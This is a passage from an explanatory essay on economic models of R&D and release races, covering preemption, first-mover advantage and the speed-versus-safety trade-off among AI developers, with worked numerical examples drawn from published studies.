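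Halving the delay before firms see each other's work halves the lead needed to make the follower quit. With no delay, any lead is enough. A leader that wants to slow down therefore benefits from good information about its followers. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, visibility makes restraint easier, but here it does so by discouraging the follower. In the race with delays, a larger prize makes restraint harder because it keeps tied firms sprinting for longer and makes leapfrogging more likely.

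### Wanting the prize, and wanting to stop a rival

Who gives up depends on more than distance from the finish. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), two players take turns moving towards a finishing line and pay for the distance they cover, with no luck involved. A player's strength depends on how far it has to go, how much it values the prize, how patient it is, and how efficiently it turns spending into progress.

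If one player is clearly stronger on this combined measure, the other never tries, and the stronger player proceeds exactly as it would without a rival. If they are close, the player that moves first begins with one expensive leap to a position that makes the other give up, and can then slow down.

A player that values the prize highly enough can win from behind. Vickers gives an example where progress rises as a power of spending. If that power is one half and the players are equally patient, one that values the prize four times as highly can start almost twice as far from the finish and still make the other give up. So a lead of a few months may not discourage a government that thinks its survival depends on the technology.

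Vickers also describes work with Harris on a race in which one firm's only aim is to stop the other from winning. Their example is a monopolist that already has a good technology and wants to keep a newcomer out of its market. A safety-focused developer is in a similar position if it cares more about stopping a careless rival from getting a dangerous technology first than about having that technology.

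The blocker has an advantage in this race because it is content if nobody finishes, while the newcomer gains only by finishing. The newcomer may therefore give up even if it is closer to the finish, values the prize more and does research more efficiently.

This is one of the more hopeful results for a developer that would like to hold back, but it's fragile. The blocker must be able and willing to finish first if the newcomer makes a serious attempt. If the technology is dangerous, the blocker has to come close to building it to be in that position. The newcomer also has to know that the blocker can and would finish first, and Harris and Vickers assume that both players can see each other's positions exactly. They couldn't find a manageable way to add uncertainty to the model.

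### How hard leaders and followers work

Harris and Vickers combined luck with position in a simpler race. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes. A follower that falls behind eases off but doesn't necessarily stop.

Vickers's thesis contains a similar model, a tug-of-war in which the prize goes to the first firm to get a set number of stages ahead. *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* (2022) explains that each turn of such a contest is a small Lee–Wilde race. When one of two level firms gets a stage ahead, it keeps working at the same rate, but the follower halves its rate. When the gap is two stages, the leader works at half the original rate and the follower at an eighth. The leader then has a four in five chance of completing the next stage, and the two firms' combined rate of work is 69 percent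 lower than when they were level.

Few real contests are tugs-of-war, so Vickers also considers a race to complete three stages. The prize is worth 1, and a firm's rate in the table is its chance per unit of time of completing its current stage. The chances of winning follow from Vickers's rates.

| Stages left for leader / follower | Leader's rate | Follower's rate | Combined rate | Leader's chance of winning |
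|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 3 (level) | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.598 | 50% |
| 2 / 3 | 0.308 | 0.190 | 0.498 | 77% |
| 1 / 3 | 0.170 | 0.069 | 0.239 | 94% |
| 2 / 2 (level) | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.718 | 50% |
| 1 / 2 | 0.378 | 0.250 | 0.628 | 80% |
| 1 / 1 (level) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1.333 | 50% |

The work is slowest when one firm is two stages ahead. It is fastest, at more than five times that speed, when both firms are one stage from the end. This pattern is unfortunate if the technology's last stages are the most dangerous, as in Gan's takeoff scenario.

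It also means that the effect of speeding up depends on where the developer starts. If a developer that is already ahead completes another stage, its rival slows down. With one stage left against the rival's three, the developer can slow down too and still have a 94 percent chance of winning. If the developer is instead behind, with two stages left against the rival's one, completing a stage draws it level. Its chance of winning rises from 20 to 50 percent, but the rival's rate jumps from 0.378 to 0.667 and the combined rate more than doubles.

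Grossman and Shapiro find the same pattern in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1985), where two firms race through two stages. The leader puts more effort into research than the follower, and both increase their effort if the follower catches up.

All these models assume that the race ends with a single winner, which fits AI badly for reasons discussed later. Vickers partly relaxes this assumption by considering a series of innovations, each of which changes the firms' market positions before the next. When competition between their products is fierce, the leading firm tends to have more to gain from the next innovation, and its dominance grows. When competition is milder, the trailing firm may have more to gain, and the two may take turns in the lead. In that kind of market, a developer could not count on discouraging its rivals permanently.

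### What people and companies do

In experiments, followers are harder to discourage than theory predicts. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model of a multi-stage race in a laboratory. Tied competitors invested more as they neared the end, as the model predicts. But participants generally invested more as they made progress, so the rivalry may not have been the cause. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and the contest did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Zizzo concludes that the evidence gives "only limited support to the theory".

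These results weaken the case for building a lead and then slowing down, because that plan relies on followers easing off. In the AI race experiment, participants who were behind leaned towards the unsafe option, which is another reason to doubt the plan.

A later experiment by Yves Breitmoser, Jonathan Tan and Daniel Zizzo, published in 2010, fits the theory better. Their races had no fixed end and offered repeated prizes. In theory, small changes in the set-up decide whether competition lasts or one firm becomes entrenched in the lead. The participants were much less sensitive to such changes, and in most versions of the game one of them became entrenched. They invested most when they were close to each other. Together, the two experiments suggest that a close race may well be a fast one, but a developer shouldn't count on any particular lead to make its rivals give up.

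Evidence from industry also suggests that followers keep trying. The economist Josh Lerner studied makers of hard disk drives between 1971 and 1988 and found that firms behind the leader were the most likely to innovate. This may be because, unlike in a race with a single prize, a firm that fell behind could still sell the second-best drive, or the best one the next year.

It is hard to tell from spending figures whether companies are responding to each other. In a 1994 study of research programmes at ten large drug companies, Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson found only a weak link between one company's investment and its rivals' after allowing for new scientific opportunities that attracted every company at the same time. Similarly, if two AI companies expand their research in the same quarter, one may be responding to the other, or both may have noticed that a new method works.

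## What it is worth to arrive or release first

In most models of patent races, the contest ends with the discovery, but a developer with a finished product must still choose when to release it. Further testing makes the product safer, but a rival with a similar product may release first. How long the developer should test depends on how much it would lose by releasing second.

### Releasing just before the rival

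Suppose two firms have each finished a similar product. Each product starts with a 50 percent chance of a serious fault, and testing halves that chance every three months. Each firm spends 0.5 a month while it waits. If the first firm to release has a working product, it earns 70 and the other earns 30 with a later version. If the first firm's product is faulty, it loses 50, and the other firm can take its time over testing and earns 70.

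| Month of first release | Chance of a serious fault | Expected earnings of the first firm | Expected earnings of the second firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 | 50 |
| 3 | 25% | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | 12.5% | 55 | 35 |
| 12 | 3.1% | 66 | 31 |
| 15 | 1.6% | 68 | 31 |

A firm with no rival would earn 100 from a working product and lose 50 on a faulty one, so it would test for about 15 months. With a rival, neither firm can wait that long. If one plans to release in month 15, the other can earn 68 instead of 31 by releasing a few days earlier. The first firm can foresee this and choose an even earlier date, and so on back to month 3, when going first is worth no more than going second. Fear of the rival moves the release a year earlier and raises the chance of a serious fault from under 2 percent to 25 percent. If a fault would do 1,000 of damage to outsiders, their expected loss rises from about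 15 to 250.

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) is the standard analysis of this kind of preemption. When two firms are choosing when to adopt a new technology, the threat of preemption makes adopting first and second equally profitable, because the first firm adopts so early that it loses the advantage of being first. This equality doesn't always hold with more than two firms. Fudenberg and Tirole also find that if the gain from preemption is small enough, both firms can adopt late, at the date that is best for them jointly.

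The firms in the example rush because each believes the other might release first. Suppose one of them is a safety-focused developer that is content to be second and can convince its rival of this. The rival would then test for a little over 14 months, which is the best choice for a firm whose first place is secure. It would still test for 12 months even if a faulty product cost it nothing beyond lost sales. But a third firm that might release early would bring the rush back.

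If the developer can't make such a promise believable, it may do some good by releasing first. Suppose its product is half as likely to be faulty as the rival's at any date. The rival then has less to gain from being second, so it is now willing to release after about two and a half months. If the developer releases just before that, the chance of a fault is 14 percent, compared with 29 percent if the rival goes first. Removing the rival's reason to hurry would still be much better.

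### When both firms want to be second

Followers can learn from a pioneer's mistakes and copy what works. *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, a 2012 handbook chapter by the business scholars Lieberman and Montgomery, cites Edwin Mansfield's finding that imitators could duplicate patented innovations for about 65 percent of the pioneer's cost, and that they duplicated 60 percent of them within four years.

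If the advantage of releasing second is large enough, each firm wants the other to go first, a situation game theorists call a war of attrition. Suppose releasing first is worth 20, releasing second is worth 50, and each month of waiting costs each firm 2. In the equilibrium where both firms behave alike, each has a hazard of release of one in fifteen a month. Waiting another month then gives a firm a one in fifteen chance of gaining 30 because the other releases first, which just covers the cost. On average, seven and a half months pass before either firm releases. The cost of waiting cancels the expected gain from being second, so each firm's expected profit is only 20, the same as if it had released first at once.

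The delay helps outsiders only if somebody uses it to make the product safer. If the dangers become visible only in use, both firms may wait for months and learn nothing. A safety-focused developer might then go first with a small release, because it also values what its rivals would learn from the release.

A later release can also be more profitable because the technology keeps improving. *Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) models two firms that can each launch one version of a steadily improving product. The firm that launches first has the market to itself for a while, but the second sells a better product. If buyers differ enough in how much they will pay for quality, the two products don't compete fiercely, and the second firm earns more in total. The first firm would prefer to be second but can't make the other go first, so it launches when it would have if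 nobody could preempt it. If buyers are too much alike, the firms go back to launching early to preempt each other.

A developer can justify taking longer if customers will pay for a safer or more reliable version. This reward for waiting disappears if customers can't tell which product is safer.

### The value of waiting before an irreversible step

Some releases are hard to undo. If a company publishes the weights of an AI model (the numbers that make up the trained system), it can't recall the copies that people have downloaded.

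In a 1974 paper on the development of natural areas, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that someone who expects to learn more should be more reluctant to do something irreversible, even if they are not averse to risk. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later applied the same idea to company investment in *Investment under Uncertainty*. The opportunity to invest resembles a financial option, and a firm that invests gives up the option of waiting for better information.

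Suppose a release has a 70 percent chance of bringing benefits of 100 and a 30 percent chance of doing damage of 150. Releasing now has an expected value of 25 (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150). A year of testing would show whether the product is safe, but would reduce the benefits by a tenth. The developer would then release the product only if it was safe, so waiting has an expected value of 63 (0.7 × 90).

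A rival reduces the value of waiting. Suppose a firm receives all the benefits and pays for all the damage from its own product, but gets nothing if a rival releases first. It should still wait unless the rival has more than a 60 percent chance of releasing first during the year.

A safety-focused developer should be more patient than this, because it also counts how the rival's product helps or harms everyone. Suppose the rival's product is as risky as its own. If the rival releases first, people are no worse off than if the developer had released immediately, so the developer should wait however likely it is to be beaten. If the rival's product has a 45 percent chance of being harmful, the expected value of the rival's release is −12.5. Even if an immediate release would keep that product off the market, the developer should wait unless its chance of being beaten is above about one half.

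*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) studies the same problem at an earlier stage, when firms decide whether to start research. Each of two firms can pay a fixed cost to begin a project, which then has a constant hazard of success. The first firm to succeed earns a patent whose value fluctuates randomly.

Suppose a project costs 40 and has a hazard rate of success of 0.2 a year. The discount rate is 5 percent, and the value of the patent has no trend but a volatility of 20 percent a year. By Weeds's formulas, a firm with no rival would break even by starting when the patent was worth 50. It does best to wait until the patent is worth 93, because the value might fall after it has spent the money. With a rival, one firm starts at 52, only 2 above break-even instead of 43, and the other starts at 119.

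Rivalry can also make both firms wait longer than a single firm would. Once one firm starts, the other risks losing the patent while it waits, so it has a reason to follow sooner. A firm that expects this reaction may prefer not to start the race. This extra delay can occur when going first is never worth more than waiting together. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until somebody breaks away near the end. A leader that hopes for mutual restraint therefore has some reason to want a rival that can respond quickly.

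### Publishing before the work is ready

Researchers often don't know whether anyone else has had the same idea. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models researchers who have breakthroughs in private and decide how long to develop them before publishing. The first to publish gets priority, meaning credit for the discovery.

If a researcher who comes second gets nothing, they should keep working as long as the paper's value grows by a larger percentage each month than the monthly hazard of being scooped. Suppose a paper reaches half its full quality in three months and gains half of the remaining quality every three months after that. If the hazard is 5 percent a month, the researcher should publish after seven and a half months, at 82 percent of full quality. If it is 20 percent, they should publish after a little over three months, at 54 percent.

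The hazard also depends on how long the other researchers wait, so when one hurries, the others have a reason to hurry too. Bobtcheff and colleagues find that improving researchers' ability to discover ideas and improving their ability to develop them have contrasting effects.

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) find this kind of rushing in structural biology. They use data from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of molecular structures with objective measures of each structure's quality. The structures with the most scientific potential attracted more competition, and scientists completed them faster and to a lower standard. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publication and priority, which suggests that competition contributed to the poor quality. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost of improving the low-quality structures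 since 1971 at between 1.5 and 8.8 billion dollars.

This is better evidence of preemption than a model can give, and it's discouraging for safety because people rushed the most important projects the most. It also suggests that a developer's motives can make a difference, since people in the same field who cared less about being first rushed less.

### What happened to firms that were first

Firms may misjudge how much they would lose by being second. Until the 1980s, business schools and consultants taught that a company should be first into a market, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. In 1988, Lieberman and Montgomery argued that being first helps only through particular mechanisms. A pioneer may keep a lead in technology, take scarce resources such as good locations, or gain customers who would find it difficult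 or expensive to switch. In 1998 they added network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it.

Early studies found large advantages to being first. Many used a database called PIMS, in which businesses described their own history. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, point out two serious faults in this evidence. It included only businesses that had survived, and 52 percent of them called themselves pioneers, sometimes several competitors in the same market. After the real pioneer had disappeared, a successful firm's staff could easily come to believe that their firm had been first.

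Golder and Tellis instead used books and periodicals, where possible from the time each market was forming, to find the first firm to sell each kind of product. They studied 50 product categories and calculated results for 36 of them. They also looked at "early leaders", the firms with the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly.

| Group | Failed | Average market share | Still market leader |
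|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneers in PIMS | Not counted | About 30% | Almost half |
| Pioneers in historical records | 47% | 10% | 11% |
| Early leaders in historical records | 8% | 28% | 53% |

The surviving pioneers in the historical records had an average share of 19 percent, so leaving out the failures explains about half of the difference between 10 and 30 percent. Golder and Tellis attribute the rest mainly to how the earlier studies identified pioneers. One of those studies, for example, treated Miller Lite as the first light beer, but Trommer's Red Letter had gone on sale 14 years earlier.

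The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years after them in markets that began after the Second World War. This comparison has its own selection problem, because a firm counts as an early leader only if it has already succeeded. That row of the table omits the many followers that never led a market, so the gap is weak evidence that firms do better by entering later.

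The results also depend on how researchers define a market. Golder and Tellis count Xerox as a follower in copying machines, behind 3M's Thermofax. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox was the pioneer in plain-paper copiers. A pioneer counted as a failure may still have made money, since "failure" includes any brand that stopped selling under its original name.

Profit is a better measure of what being first is worth, but fewer studies have used it. Boulding and Christen (2003), in *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage*, find that pioneering businesses earn higher profits than later entrants for about 12 to 14 years and lower profits after that. Pioneers gain on the demand side, but their higher costs eventually outweigh the gain. Patents, a strong market position and customers who learn little about the alternatives can together preserve the advantage.

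A disadvantage that starts after 12 years will discourage few companies from hurrying, especially if their investors expect returns sooner. For a safety-focused developer, though, early profits matter mostly because they can pay for things like safety research and the means to stay near the front.

Even the early profits may not come from being first. Firms with more skill or money may be more likely to enter early, and they might have done well whenever they entered. Boulding and Christen find strong support for treating when a firm enters as a choice that depends on its strengths.

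The advantage is weaker where technology changes quickly. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla found that pioneers were more likely to thrive when the market developed slowly and there were no important technological advances. In a later study of European mobile telephone companies, the pioneers of second-generation networks had larger market shares and higher profits, but both advantages disappeared when the third generation arrived.

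*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* reports a similar pattern across 36 product categories. Pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later versions of the technology were much better than early ones. They did worse where buyers cared most about quality, and better where buyers wanted variety.

Followers have also become faster. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of 46 major innovations in which the average time before competitors entered the market fell from almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years between 1967 and 1986. A longer head start tends to give a pioneer a larger market share, so faster imitation reduces the pioneer's gains.

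### Being first in AI

AI models improve quickly, and buyers mostly agree that a better model gives more accurate answers and completes more tasks. These conditions make it easiest for a newer product to overtake the first. A business whose software sends requests to one company's model can often redirect them to another, while a person with years of saved conversations has more reason to stay.

OpenAI's experience since releasing ChatGPT in 2022 fits this expectation fairly well. In August 2025, *OpenAI is at a classic strategy crossroads involving its 'moat'* (Colvin, 2025) described ChatGPT as having a "massive lead", but the company still faced the question of what would protect it from competitors. Oreskovic and Clifford (2025) recall that in December 2024 ChatGPT was gaining users so fast that OpenAI complained of a shortage of computing power. A year later, its chief executive, Sam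 Altman, had declared a "code red" to focus the company on its core products.

By May 2026, some observers thought OpenAI had lost its lead in AI. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *How did OpenAI fumble its lead in AI* (2026) attributes this partly to heavy spending on too many projects, from video to apps. Anthropic had withheld a Claude model in 2022, which let ChatGPT reach the public first. It concentrated on coding and business customers, and withholding that early model evidently did not shut it out of the market.

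Another of the blog's explanations is that the first company attracted the most public scrutiny and lawsuits, a disadvantage that followers can partly avoid. The spending is weaker evidence about timing, because a company can take on too many projects whether it enters first or later.

If being first is worth less than AI companies suppose, they are giving up time for safety work for very little. If arriving earlier improved a company's odds of winning only half as much as Gan assumes, the threshold for accepting another month of delay would drop from 8.3 to 4.5 percent. But if each company still believes that first place is decisive, they will hurry even if that belief is false.

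More advanced AI could also make an early lead last longer than it did in older markets. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) simulates competition over artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. In some simulations, knowledge spreads and followers catch up, but in others a modest lead grows into extreme economic dominance because the leader learns from how customers use its systems or spends its earnings on more infrastructure. This can happen even if the AI doesn't improve itself. A follower gains much more by responding while the gap is small than by trying to stop the leader later.

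The two kinds of growth in those simulations depend on deployment and revenue, so a developer that delays release would give up some of each kind. But if AI systems become good enough at improving their successors, the most important lead could come from using them internally, and public release dates would then be a poor way to judge who is ahead.

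## Races in which speed is bought with safety

In the races described so far, hurrying makes a technology more dangerous mainly by leaving less time for safety work. A project can also give up safety directly to gain speed, by moving staff and computers from safety research to capability research or by skipping tests. Its rivals then have a reason to do the same. Researchers have modelled this trade-off since at least 2013, and their results are relevant to a popular argument that a careful project should race so that a careless one doesn't finish first.

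### Racing to the Precipice

Much of this work starts from a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

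A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. If μ is 10, that point seldom makes up for a lack of skill, but if μ is 0.5, even the least skilled team can beat a fully careful one by taking no precautions.

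How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know. Suppose no team knows anybody's skill, including its own. This is less odd than it sounds, because a team can know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the team gains esε/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the lower safety costs it ε. The gain equals the cost when

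s = μ/(en),

and teams choose full safety if μ is at least en. More teams mean less safety because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous. The advantage it gets from cutting corners is as large as before.

If each team knows only its own skill, x, it chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams gamble, and strong teams can afford precautions. The most skilled team still wins, so the danger is greatest when all the teams happen to be weak.

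If everybody's skill is public, the result depends on the leader's advantage in skill over the second team, Δ. When the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by dropping to s − Δ. That is worth doing if s − Δ is more than (1 − e)s, which is what the second team gets by letting the leader win. The leader therefore chooses

s = Δ/e,

or full safety if Δ is at least e. A leader that is 0.3 ahead, with an enmity of 1 between the teams, chooses a safety level of only 0.3 and has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster.

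The overall risk is the average over all the skill levels the teams might have. In these formulas, k stands for en − e + 1.

| What teams know | Overall risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 1 − μ/(en), or 0 if μ ≥ en |
| Their own skill | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k) if μ < k; otherwise kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everybody's skill | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) if μ ≥ e |

With μ at 2, they give these risks:

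| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | Everybody's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and the race is always safest when no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. The other patterns have exceptions. When teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot, extra teams make the race safer, because at least one of them is likely to be skilled enough to win while still being careful. With μ at 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 2.1 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Knowing rivals' skill can also reduce the risk. With two teams and both μ and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 78 percent if they know only their own skill and 67 percent if they also know each other's.

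Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity. If enmities differ and skill is public, the outcome depends on the second team's enmity, because the leader cuts safety only as far as it must to avoid being overtaken. A safety-focused developer that doesn't mind who succeeds has an enmity of 0. If it is second, it will never cut safety to overtake, so the leader can be fully safe. If it leads a rival with an enmity of 1 by 0.3 in skill, cutting safety to stay ahead leads to the 70 percent risk above. It would do better to commit to full safety and let the rival pass, because the rival would then need to lower its safety only to just under 0.7, for a risk of about 30 percent. With a lead of more than 0.5, staying ahead would be safer. These comparisons treat a rival's safe success as harmless, which a developer that fears misuse would not accept.

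### Adding luck

The team with the highest score always wins in that model, so a tiny bit of corner-cutting can decide the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If k₁ and k₂ are the states' scores, the first state wins with probability

exp(mk₁) ÷ (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6, and 99 percent if m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to improve a state's chances.

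Decisiveness also affects whether states are safer knowing each other's capabilities. A state has less reason to cut corners if it learns that its rival is far ahead or far behind, and more if it learns that the race is close. With an enmity of 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness, m, is above about 6, and safer below that. So the warning about knowing too much applies mainly to races in which luck matters little. When luck matters more, openness reduces the danger, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, though for a different reason.

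Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of a close, visible race with the launch of Sputnik in October 1957. The United States had given its own satellite programme low priority, but it hurried after the launch and put a satellite into orbit four months later. The example hardly tests the model, because the researchers chose their examples knowing how each had turned out.

The model also covers races in which the loser can cause a disaster too. This is closer to AI, where several companies deploy similar systems. A state then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. Suppose winner and loser affect the overall risk equally, enmity is 1, and neither state knows its own or its rival's skill. Each then chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's safety mattered, unless it would have been fully safe in that case.

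### When a safety advance is spent on speed

Better safety methods can make a race more dangerous if they lead projects to deploy something they would otherwise have held back. Economists call this risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states whose knowledge of a technology grows at random through three levels. At any time, a state can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. At the third level, it has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk.

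In one example, enmity between two states is low and one is a level ahead. Their choices depend on the danger of deploying their most capable version. If the danger is below about 17 percent, both deploy it immediately. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind may wait. Above about 20 percent, both may wait, and if the state that is behind catches up before either has mastered the technology, they deploy only the weaker version.

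Suppose researchers reduce the danger of the most capable version from 22 to 16 percent. With the other settings in the example, the overall chance of a disaster rises from about 4 to 17 percent, because both states stop waiting. Even if the researchers reduced the danger to 6 percent, the overall chance would be slightly over 6 percent, higher than at the start. These figures assume that the states settle on the safest available equilibrium.

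If enmity is so high that both states would deploy their most capable version of the technology however dangerous it is, any improvement in its safety makes people safer. Safety researchers therefore have more reason to worry about risk compensation when companies are holding a product back because it is dangerous than when they have already released it.

Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race isn't always the most dangerous. A follower that hates losing may gamble on a poorly understood version if that gives it a reasonable chance of winning, whereas if it caught up, it could get the same performance more safely. A follower with little chance of winning even if it gambles is more likely to wait. This complicates the plan of building a lead and then slowing down, because a lead too small to make the rival give up may make it reckless.

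### Who gets more computing power

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. Performance rises with the computing power devoted to it, raised to the exponent β, and safety rises in the same way with exponent α. Safety also becomes harder to achieve as performance improves, by a degree that the parameter θ measures.

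Cheaper computing power for everyone makes identical developers safer if θ is less than α/β, and less safe if θ is greater. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them, so that α/β is 1. If a developer doubles the computing power it uses for both, its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19 percent when θ is 0.5, but fall by 16 percent when θ is 1.5.

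If one developer's computing power is subsidised so heavily that nobody else can compete, it can spend freely on safety and the risk falls towards zero. But a moderate subsidy to a somewhat more careful developer often makes the race more dangerous, because its rival cuts safety to keep up and the careful developer may not be able to make up for that. Subsidising the less careful developer is sometimes safer, because it relieves the pressure on the developer most likely to cut corners.

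Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by computer over many settings but did not prove them. The developers in their model also want to win, and value safety only because a disaster would hurt them. The researchers note that a developer that cared only about safety wouldn't face the same pressure. Still, anyone who wants to help a careful company by funding or working for it should ask whether their help would end the contest or only make it closer.

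### Racing for a prize that is worse than nothing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction into speed and the risk rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each firm expects to lose more from the technology than it gains. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner. With few firms, it also makes the technology safer, but beyond the critical number it makes the technology more dangerous.

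In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda says a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they joined such a race, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

Whether a firm should withdraw from a dangerous race depends on how much its withdrawal would reduce the danger and on whose losses it counts. Suppose two equal firms compete for a prize of 100, with a 60 percent chance of a disaster in which neither wins the prize and each loses 200. A firm that stays in the race expects −100. If it withdrew and the danger stayed the same, it would expect −120. It therefore stays, although both firms would be better off if nobody built the technology. If its withdrawal would reduce the danger to below 50 percent, it would do better to withdraw. If a disaster would also do 1,000 of damage to outsiders, a safety-focused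 developer that counts this damage should withdraw even if that reduced the danger by only two percentage points.

In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a greater risk of catastrophe makes firms or governments race under more conditions, because they prefer a slim chance of surviving as the winner to certain doom as a follower. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a high enough hazard stops even selfish firms from racing. The results differ because a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model can lower the hazard by slowing down, whereas a follower in the other model is doomed anyway. For AI, certain doom for every follower is a very strong assumption, and the first model's case for racing depends heavily on it.

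### The argument for displacing a careless rival

According to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), a post by a philosophy teacher, students who ask why anyone is still building dangerous AI are often told, "If we don't build it, they will." The version of this argument about a safety-focused developer has five premises.

1. Somebody will build the technology, whatever the careful project does.
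2. A disaster is less likely if the careful project builds it first.
3. Going faster makes the careful project more likely to be first.
4. Racing doesn't make the project much less careful, or its rivals much faster or more reckless.
5. The benefit of a more careful winner is greater than the cost of the safety work that people lose because the technology arrives sooner.

If all five are true, the project should race. The fifth is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose again that two projects each have a hazard of success of 0.1 a year, and that the risk of disaster is 20 percent if the careful one wins and 40 percent if its rival does. If only the careful project doubles its speed, its chance of winning rises to two thirds and the technology arrives 20 months sooner. The overall risk falls by 3.3 percentage points, from 30 to 26.7 percent. But if each of the 20 lost months of safety work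 would have reduced the risk by more than 0.17 points, racing makes a disaster more likely.

This threshold is low compared with Gan's scenario with a 25 percent risk of catastrophe, where an extra month lowers the risk by about 1.3 percentage points, nearly eight times the threshold. But those months come during an AI takeoff, when safety researchers have powerful models to study, and an earlier month might achieve much less. Alternatively, suppose that 20 and 40 percent are today's risks and that safety work reduces both by the same proportion each year. Racing then increases the overall risk if that proportion is more than about 10 percent.

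The second premise is harder to check, because projects judge their own carefulness. Suppose each project in the example believes it is the careful one and doubles its speed. Neither gains on the other, and both lose 30 months of safety work. Uncertainty also weakens the argument. If the project has only an even chance of being any safer than its rival, the expected saving halves, and so does the threshold, to 0.08 points a month.

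The example also assumes the fourth premise. *Racing to the Precipice* gives a reason to doubt it, because in that model every team chooses its safety level under pressure from the others. If racing raised the careful project's own risk from 20 to 25 percent, the saving would disappear, even if the lost months were worth nothing. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a project can't treat its rivals' speed as fixed when choosing its own.

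A new project also creates a problem by adding a competitor before it displaces any. Suppose four careless projects are under way, each with a hazard of success of 0.1 a year, and a careful fifth joins at the same speed. The overall risk falls from 40 to 36 percent, and the technology arrives six months sooner. If the lost time is the only drawback, joining is worthwhile unless a month of safety work removes more than 0.67 percentage points of risk. This threshold is higher than in the race between two projects because a newcomer to a crowded race does little to bring the date forward. But if the extra competition made the other four neglect safety enough to raise their risk from 40 to 45 percent, the reduction in overall risk would disappear.

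A careful newcomer might instead lead its rivals to take more care. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public entrant can improve matters in some circumstances, and they suggest that a government project designed for safety could encourage private firms to be more careful. A company that needs revenue and investors can't easily copy such a project. A careful developer could more safely merge with a rival or take over its work, since that changes who is racing without adding another team.

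### Experiments on safe and unsafe choices

Experiments can help show whether people stay careful under pressure. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han analysed the choices of 338 people who played online in pairs. Each person ran a company and chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" development in every round. Safe development moved the company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

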